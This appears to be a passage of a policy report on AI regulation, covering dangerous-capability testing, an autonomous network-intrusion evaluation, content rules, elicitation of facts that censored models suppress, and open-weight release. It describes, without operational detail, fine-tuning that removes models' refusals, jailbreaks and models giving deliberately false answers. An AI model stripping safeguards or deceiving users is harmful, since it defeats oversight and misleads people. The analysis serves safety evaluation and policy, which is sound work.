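### Capability thresholds and system cards

Laboratories use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Both conditions describe what the model can do, regardless of whether customers can get it to do so.

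Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not "rule out" the Critical level and that it had stepped up work on safeguards and security. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, because failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A developer that waited for proof could release a dangerous model because its testers had not tried hard enough to find the ability.

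OpenAI's system card of 17 November 2026 rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI still released them, with restrictions. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards on cybersecurity help. A version that refuses less often is available only to vetted security users, whose activity OpenAI monitors. OpenAI therefore applied the Critical rating to the model itself, but its decision to release depended on the safeguards and access controls around it. If a law had banned capabilities at the Critical threshold, OpenAI could not have offered either version.

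Anthropic makes the same separation by reporting results for both Mythos and Fable. Changing Fable's classifiers could make its results outdated even if the weights it shares with Mythos stay the same.

A score in a system card is hard to interpret if the card omits the test settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For Anthropic, it noted flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in some tests of weapons-related knowledge. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on 20 per cent of attempts would pass 67 per cent of the time under pass@5, so a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts could badly misjudge the result.

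These reports do not necessarily cover memorization. The four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess do not include reproducing books or revealing private facts, although companies must also consider other risks, including privacy. SB 53 is narrower still, since it focuses on harms on the scale of 50 deaths, which a memorized novel is unlikely to cause. A developer could satisfy either set of rules on dangerous capabilities without disclosing how much copyrighted text its model can reproduce. Some developers voluntarily publish memorization rates, but they usually measure them with greedy decoding, which tends to undercount memorization.

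Most developers could add a memorization figure with little extra work, because they already have the token probabilities and the training data. To make the figure useful, they would also need to report the test settings, including whether filters were on. A figure measured with filters off would help a court or regulator judge what the weights contain.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a much harder test than The Last Ones. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute designed it with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and gave it stronger security controls. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route left by its designers, so the models had to discover their own.

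GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9 reports that the median successful run cost about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody helped the models during the runs. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

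Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model's true success rate is high, though not necessarily 100 per cent. If the rate were 78 per cent, the model would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical paper on the test, cautions that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The test therefore measured latent ability. The results are good evidence that someone who obtained the model without its safeguards could use it to attack a reasonably well-protected network. Measuring how hard it would be for a customer to get around the safeguards would take a separate test of the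 public product.

The result may not apply exactly to the public model's weights, because OpenAI told the *Guardian* that the institute had tested a pre-release version. If the safeguards that were off included trained refusals as well as filters, the tested weights may have differed somewhat from those behind the public product. The EU Code's broad definition of "model" sensibly covers both versions.

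The simulation was also easier than many real targets in some respects. It had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The result is stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

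Other conditions made the task harder, such as the lack of internet access, which a real attacker would have. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more. That is right for the simulated network, but a model that succeeds there might still fail against a company with an alert security team.

An outside evaluation of the same generation of models had more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The ability had grown quickly, but the perfect score on Zero Energy is partly due to that test's lack of harder problems.

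The institute concluded that its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating. It observed a new attack on a hardened target, developed from a general goal, which closely matches the second of OpenAI's conditions. A regulator that tested only the public chatbot might have seen a refusal and missed this capability.

### Whether dangerous knowledge leads to harm

A model's ability harms nobody until someone uses it, and a person with correct instructions may still fail to carry them out. Critics of capability rules can cite a large experiment on this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

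They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The participants tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

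Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests at the time, so the result shows that such scores can be a poor guide to what a beginner will achieve with AI.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

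Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, included no effect.

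According to the participants' records, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Beginners could not easily spot these errors, which may explain why the benefit was small. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not.

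Some of these obstacles may last longer than others. A later model that gets the sequences right would remove one of them without improving anyone's manual skill in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer such errors, and they warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The trial did not test trained biologists, who would be better at catching mistakes, or models connected to automated laboratory equipment. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

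The trial is therefore a good reason to test people as well as models. The EU Code lists such "human uplift studies" among its methods, and its rule about matching likely misusers makes them especially relevant to scenarios involving beginners. But the trial does not justify ignoring what a model knows until someone causes harm with it. That would be the worst mistake in cybersecurity, where GPT-6.2 Astra carried out the attack itself, without needing anyone with laboratory skills.

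AI companies also release new models faster than trials of this kind can be completed. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight-week experiment, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A regulator making a decision about a model released in late 2026 would have evidence from 2025 on what beginners can do with AI, and much newer evidence on what the model can do by itself.

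## Content rules for outputs and the bans that reach the model

A picture made with an AI tool can be illegal even if the model has none of the abilities that safety laws cover. Most rules about such pictures, and about harmful text, apply to outputs. They define a kind of content and make someone responsible for preventing, labeling or removing it. A regulator can enforce these rules without knowing what the model's weights contain. In 2026 the UK and the EU also banned tools for making certain sexual images, and the UK's bans can apply to a file of weights that has never produced a picture.

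### Labels, safeguards and takedowns

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs as artificial in a format that software can read, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. Separately, people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

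The marking duty depends on how the content was produced, not on whether it is lawful. If a chatbot recited a chapter of *Coraline*, its provider would presumably have to mark the text as AI-generated, even though Neil Gaiman wrote it.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users in the documentation. These commitments apply whether a company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another business. A filter on the company's own chatbot would not cover the other business's customers, so the company may also need to train the model to refuse.

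The chapter does not require companies to find out what a model has memorized or remove it. This makes compliance practical, but a company that follows the chapter could still lose under the Munich court's rulings on stored works.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any "known identical copies", within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part of the law. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation for platforms that fail to comply.

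The removal duty covers services that primarily provide a forum for users' content, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. An image generator that only returns pictures to the person who requested them may therefore fall outside it. The duty to remove identical copies offers limited protection against AI-generated images, because a user can generate a slightly different picture and the victim may have to make another request. The UK has introduced its own 48-hour duty to remove intimate images in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

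### China's safety standard

China tests both training data and outputs. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China set out the tests in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy.

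The standard is formally only recommended, but one of its purposes is to support the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion. CSET, which translated it, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a company must check a random sample of it. It can't use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. The company repeats the check after collection and filters all the data before training. An appendix lists the following tests for assessors.

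| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
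| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The bank of risky questions must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. Companies update the question banks at least once a month. Assessors check the model's answers to the risky questions by hand and with software, and at least 90 per cent must pass each check.

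These tests apply more directly to the model than most output rules do. The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model outputs before any other processing, so a developer can't pass by adding a filter, though it can still pass by training the model to refuse.

The pass marks allow a lot of unacceptable material. If 2 per cent of a trillion-token dataset were unacceptable, the model would still train on about 20 billion tokens of forbidden material. The test of risky questions also doesn't specify how many times to ask each question. If a model gave an unacceptable answer to each question one time in 20, an assessor who asked each question once would record a score of about 95 per cent, a comfortable pass. Asking each question ten times would produce at least one unacceptable answer to about 40 per cent of the questions.

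### Facts that Chinese models withhold

A model can also pass an output test by withholding what it knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese open-weight models that often refuse, deflect or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests they have the facts but have learned to suppress them.

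To measure this, the researchers had another model write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They kept the 100 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to adjust their methods and tested the models on the other 90. To build a list of correct facts, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a Google model confirmed.

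They then asked each of two Qwen3 models every question ten times. A fact counted as stated if the model's answers gave it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, stated 26 per cent of the facts under ordinary questioning and 73 per cent with the most effective elicitation method. None of the elicitation methods used material about the sensitive subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model's weights.

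That was the largest gap in the study, and no method stopped the false answers entirely. The pattern also appeared in three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty under ordinary questioning and much higher with elicitation.

Casademunt and colleagues also had the Qwen3 models judge whether their own earlier answers were false. When the researchers presented those answers as another model's work, the models judged them almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that lacked the facts would have been much less accurate.

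The researchers deliberately chose questions that produced false answers, so the 26 per cent is not typical of how these models answer questions about China. They also took their list of facts from an American model. Errors or omissions in that list would affect the exact percentages, but they could hardly explain why the same Chinese model stated nearly three times as many of the listed facts under different conditions.

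The study did not test the models with the Chinese assessment, so it does not show that the standard caused the false answers. Still, the standard gives developers a reason to prefer an evasive answer to a refusal. Its refusal test uses questions a model should answer, which must include some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse at most 5 per cent of the test's questions. Accuracy has no pass mark, and assessors only check that the developer has technical measures for improving it. A bland or false answer about a sensitive event could therefore count as a success in both the refusal test and the content test, unless the assessor classified it as "false and harmful information".

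If the aim is to keep certain statements from a chatbot's users, withholding them is enough. But passing the standard's test is almost no evidence of what a model has learned. Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft the standard, and their models still contain facts that they rarely state.

### The UK offence of making an image generator for child sexual abuse

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for producing child sexual abuse images or helping someone produce them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence covers a file of model weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 72 applies to England and Wales, and the Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern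 Ireland.

The prosecution has to show what the thing was made or adapted for, but not that it ever produced an image. People accused of possession have a defence if they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People accused of possession or supply have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was a generator. Other defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence agencies, and the online safety work of the regulator Ofcom. A company that hosts files for its users commits no offence if it did not know that a file was a generator and promptly removes it on finding out.

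The government explained its reasons in a May 2026 factsheet on the Act. Offenders take ordinary image models and train them further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the adapted models to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, identified a web page with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. UK law already banned making, possessing or distributing the images, but it did not cover the adapted models.

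The offence was not in force on 25 August 2026. Parliament had passed it in April, but ministers had not yet brought section 72 into effect.

The Act also deals with a problem in the existing law, under which AI developers risked committing a crime if they tested whether a model could generate abuse images. In a 2025 letter to a fellow peer about the government's amendments, the Home Office minister David Hanson said that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards were failing.

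Sections 111 and 112 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, let the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers could examine whether someone made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, and whether people could use it that way. The power covers extreme pornography and intimate images as well as child sexual abuse images. A tester has no protection until the government has made the regulations and authorised that tester.

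UK law treats a model's purpose differently from its abilities. It is a crime to adapt a model to make abuse images, but if an ordinary model can make them, authorised testers are expected to find the problem and developers to fix it.

### Nudification tools

"Nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. Section 99 of the UK Act, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, so a company can't avoid liability by calling its undressing app a fashion tool.

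Developers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. In *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice acknowledge that the offence is one of strict liability, so the prosecution need not prove a guilty state of mind. They think it fair to make defendants prove the defence because defendants know what steps they took. That is reasonable for a company with records of its tests and filters, but harder on a hobbyist who published a model and kept no records.

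The EU used the Digital Omnibus on AI to add its own ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The ban covers nudification apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

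Michael McNamara, one of the two lawmakers who led the negotiations in the European Parliament, called the measure an "outright ban" in the Parliament's announcement. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) calls it conditional, because it applies to images made without consent. The difference hardly matters for an app built to undress strangers, but it matters more for a general image editor, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed.

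| | UK, child sexual abuse images | UK, intimate images | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying | Making, adapting or supplying | Placing on the market or putting into service |
| Can cover weights alone | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
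| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | In effect since 2 December 2026 |

The EU ban applies to AI systems, so it may not cover model weights shared on their own. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Selling an app built around a nudification model in the EU breaks the rule, but someone who shares only the weights could argue that the ban does not apply.

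### Why lawmakers went further

Output rules usually have to allow for lawful uses of the same tool. Child sexual abuse images have no lawful use outside narrow exceptions such as police work, so a ban on models adapted to make them takes nothing useful from the public, because anyone who wants to make other pictures can use the original model. Intimate images of adults can be lawful if the person consents, which probably explains why the UK offence for them doesn't cover possession and counts safeguards in a developer's favour.

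A second difficulty is that if a law applied only to models that had produced abuse images, an investigator might have to generate a new image to prove the case, and it could show a real child. Under section 72, prosecutors can rely instead on the training pictures, the seller's description of the file or messages between offenders. An output-based law would also apply only after harm had occurred, and one adapted model can produce any number of images on a private computer, where no platform could remove them.

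A ban on any model able to make such images would be far too broad. An ordinary image model may be able to produce illegal pictures that nobody trained it to make, so everyone who had downloaded it could be a criminal. The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse. But the Act contains no such exemption, so developers have to rely on the words "made or adapted for use", which a court would probably read as requiring purpose.

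That reading leaves some hard cases. Suppose someone trains a model on lawful adult pornography, and offenders then widely use the model to make abuse images. The person who trained it may never have intended this but may have known about it for months and kept distributing the model. Unlike the intimate-image offence, section 72 has no reasonable-person test for such situations.

### Whether the reasoning extends to general-purpose models

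Most of these arguments fail for a general-purpose model. Such a model has many lawful uses, and so do most of its individual abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into networks is also useful to the people who defend them. Proof is usually easier too, because researchers can extract a novel or attack a simulated network without producing anything like an abuse image. (Working instructions for a biological weapon are an exception, since a tester may not want them to exist even in a private file.)

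A purpose test would also miss the models that safety laws mainly target. OpenAI did not build Astra for criminals, so a ban on models made for crime would not cover it, however capable it became. That is a good reason for the systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act to depend on capabilities instead. A purpose test works better for specialised versions of general models, such as one that someone has fine-tuned and advertised for stealing passwords. The seller's conduct shows the purpose, and banning that version leaves the original model available for lawful work.

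The defence in section 99 would be easier to extend. It lets a developer keep a model with a dangerous ability if the developer proves that it took all reasonable steps against misuse. For a general-purpose model, a court would have to decide whether those steps include resisting jailbreaks and fine-tuning, or only blocking plain requests. The choice matters because, in the case of the Chinese models, an assessor who relied on plain questions would have missed most of the facts that the smaller Qwen3 model could state.

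Authorised testing is useful for any ability that a developer cannot legally demonstrate. A law that requires companies to measure what their models can do must also allow them to produce and handle the results.

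## Release of open-weight models

A model's outputs are the least reliable guide to what people can do with it when its weights are public, because users can run it without the developer's filters and train it further. The developer also cannot take the weights back.

### What a developer gives up

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models, which ran on servers under its control, for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company that had published its models' weights could not have done this. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the main risks of open release include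 that models cannot be recalled and that their built-in safeguards are easy to get around.

| Control | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | The developer runs and updates the filters | Only if whoever runs the model adds filters |
| Detecting misuse and closing accounts | Possible | The developer cannot see how people use the model |
| Trained refusals | Stay in place, though a jailbreak may get past them | Last until someone trains them away |
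| Correcting the weights | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who choose the new version |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Existing copies remain |

Trained refusals are released with the weights, but they offer little protection. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can remove them within minutes in some cases. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model produced instructions, which shows that the refusal was gone but not that the instructions would have worked.

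Some people remove refusals for good reasons. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. The developer can still filter its own service, but not the thief's copy. Theft differs from release mainly in who benefits. A thief may keep the weights secret, so fewer criminals get them, but researchers and defenders don't get them either, and the developer may not know that it has lost control.

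Hardware limits who can use the largest open models. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. MacCarthy therefore thinks a government could restrict a dangerous model by acting against Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers focus more on firms that provide access. Such measures would stop many casual users, but not a criminal group or foreign government that had already downloaded the model and had its own servers.

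### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the danger of open models by reporting how often they refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

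Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises with access to a browser and a command line.

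One biology test asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the score partly by removing refusals and partly by making the model more capable. That distinction matters little for a decision about release, because an attacker can do the extra training too.

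A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests and found the two models about equal on average.

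In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test. None of the models could break into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Fine-tuning made little difference, since the original model had never refused these tasks and failed mostly because of poor time management and clumsy use of tools. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

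Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three did about as well as the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public. They had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

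The evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before publication. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined to delay the release in order to gather more sensitive biology data and fine-tune the model on it. Reviewers also wanted to drop a test of laboratory protocols because many of its questions might contain errors, but OpenAI kept it.

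The missing data is the more serious problem. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and that restoring documents removed before the original training might have increased the model's abilities further. In biology, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several datasets, which was much milder than the filtering that made O'Brien and colleagues' models ignorant of hazardous topics. The reduction seems to have had little effect, since OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without it and scored about the same on biology tests.

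Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the model more attempts, and estimated that it would need 367 per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking exercises. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

The study is a good example for later releases because it tested the version an attacker would use, but its reassuring result is out of date. gpt-oss could not get into a simple simulated network without hints. A year later, in November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 as Critical for cybersecurity.

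### Tests of the 2026 releases

Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo with benchmark results for coding, science and office work, none of which measures what an attacker could do after fine-tuning the model. No published study like OpenAI's appears to exist for Ergo, for Mistral Large 4, or for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The lack of a published study is weak evidence about what the companies did privately. Amazon and Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so if their models meet its definition of systemic risk, the AI Office should have risk assessments for them, though the public cannot read these.

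Open models have come close to closed ones in some kinds of work, according to Amazon's figures. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, however, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable 70.2. A developer therefore can't infer from an open model's general ranking whether it is safe or dangerous.

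Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. The institute examined Chinese models from April, before Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the same gap applied to hacking, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and one company's decision to stop publishing weights could make it wrong.

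### The EU's exemption and the rule for modifiers

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information packs to companies that build on the models. Developers outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely.

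Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts use above a certain number of users does not qualify for the exemption. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so Llama probably does not qualify, even though anyone can download it.

Developers of all general-purpose models, open or not, still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so a company that wants to publish the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps its weights private. But if it publishes the weights and follows the Code, its safeguards have to withstand fine-tuning.

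The Act also has to decide who is responsible after someone else changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A modifier who doesn't know that figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 10^{25} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

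The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

This rule protects small businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on biology papers, using roughly 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training rises in proportion to the amount of text, so someone could repeat the attack hundreds of times before using a third of the original computing power.

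A person who removes a model's refusals therefore almost never becomes its provider. The original developer has to anticipate such changes before release, so a test like OpenAI's matters more for compliance than any later check on people who modify the model.

### Three changes of direction in US policy

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence, assess it against indicators of risk and be ready to act. Its main measure was marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models or other technology. The report did not set a level of marginal risk at which the government should intervene.

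Six months later the Biden administration introduced the first US export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* highlights the rule's broad exclusion for published weights. The exclusion can be defended on practical grounds, because export law has little power over information that is already public, though it seems odd that a company could escape the control by giving its model to everyone. Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would be rescinded.

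The June 2026 order to Anthropic went much further, covering access to hosted models as well as transfers of weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this "unprecedented". Lawyers disputed whether using a model over the internet is an export. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

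The administration also created a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published the framework. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the government asks companies to submit closed American models with leading cybersecurity abilities but not American open-weight ones, although it could review those later if their abilities increase sharply.

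This exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous after release, the government can ask the company to add filters or switch it off. It has neither option once a model's weights are public, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. He agrees with them that a general ban would be a mistake, but wants open models to go through the same reviews as closed ones.

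He also answers the objection that testing is pointless if people can remove the safeguards. He argues that people can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards too, and that this does not excuse its developer from installing them. His reply supports testing more than it supports the safeguards themselves. A review that measured the public version's refusals would be of little use, but one that tested the model after hostile fine-tuning could inform the decision whether to publish it.

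Chinese open-weight models have caused a separate dispute in Washington. In July 2026, officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and threatened sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not placed any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over the accusations. It instead describes technical defences by American companies and bans on government purchases. These measures concern intellectual property and competition more than what Chinese models can do.

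### China's proposed export controls

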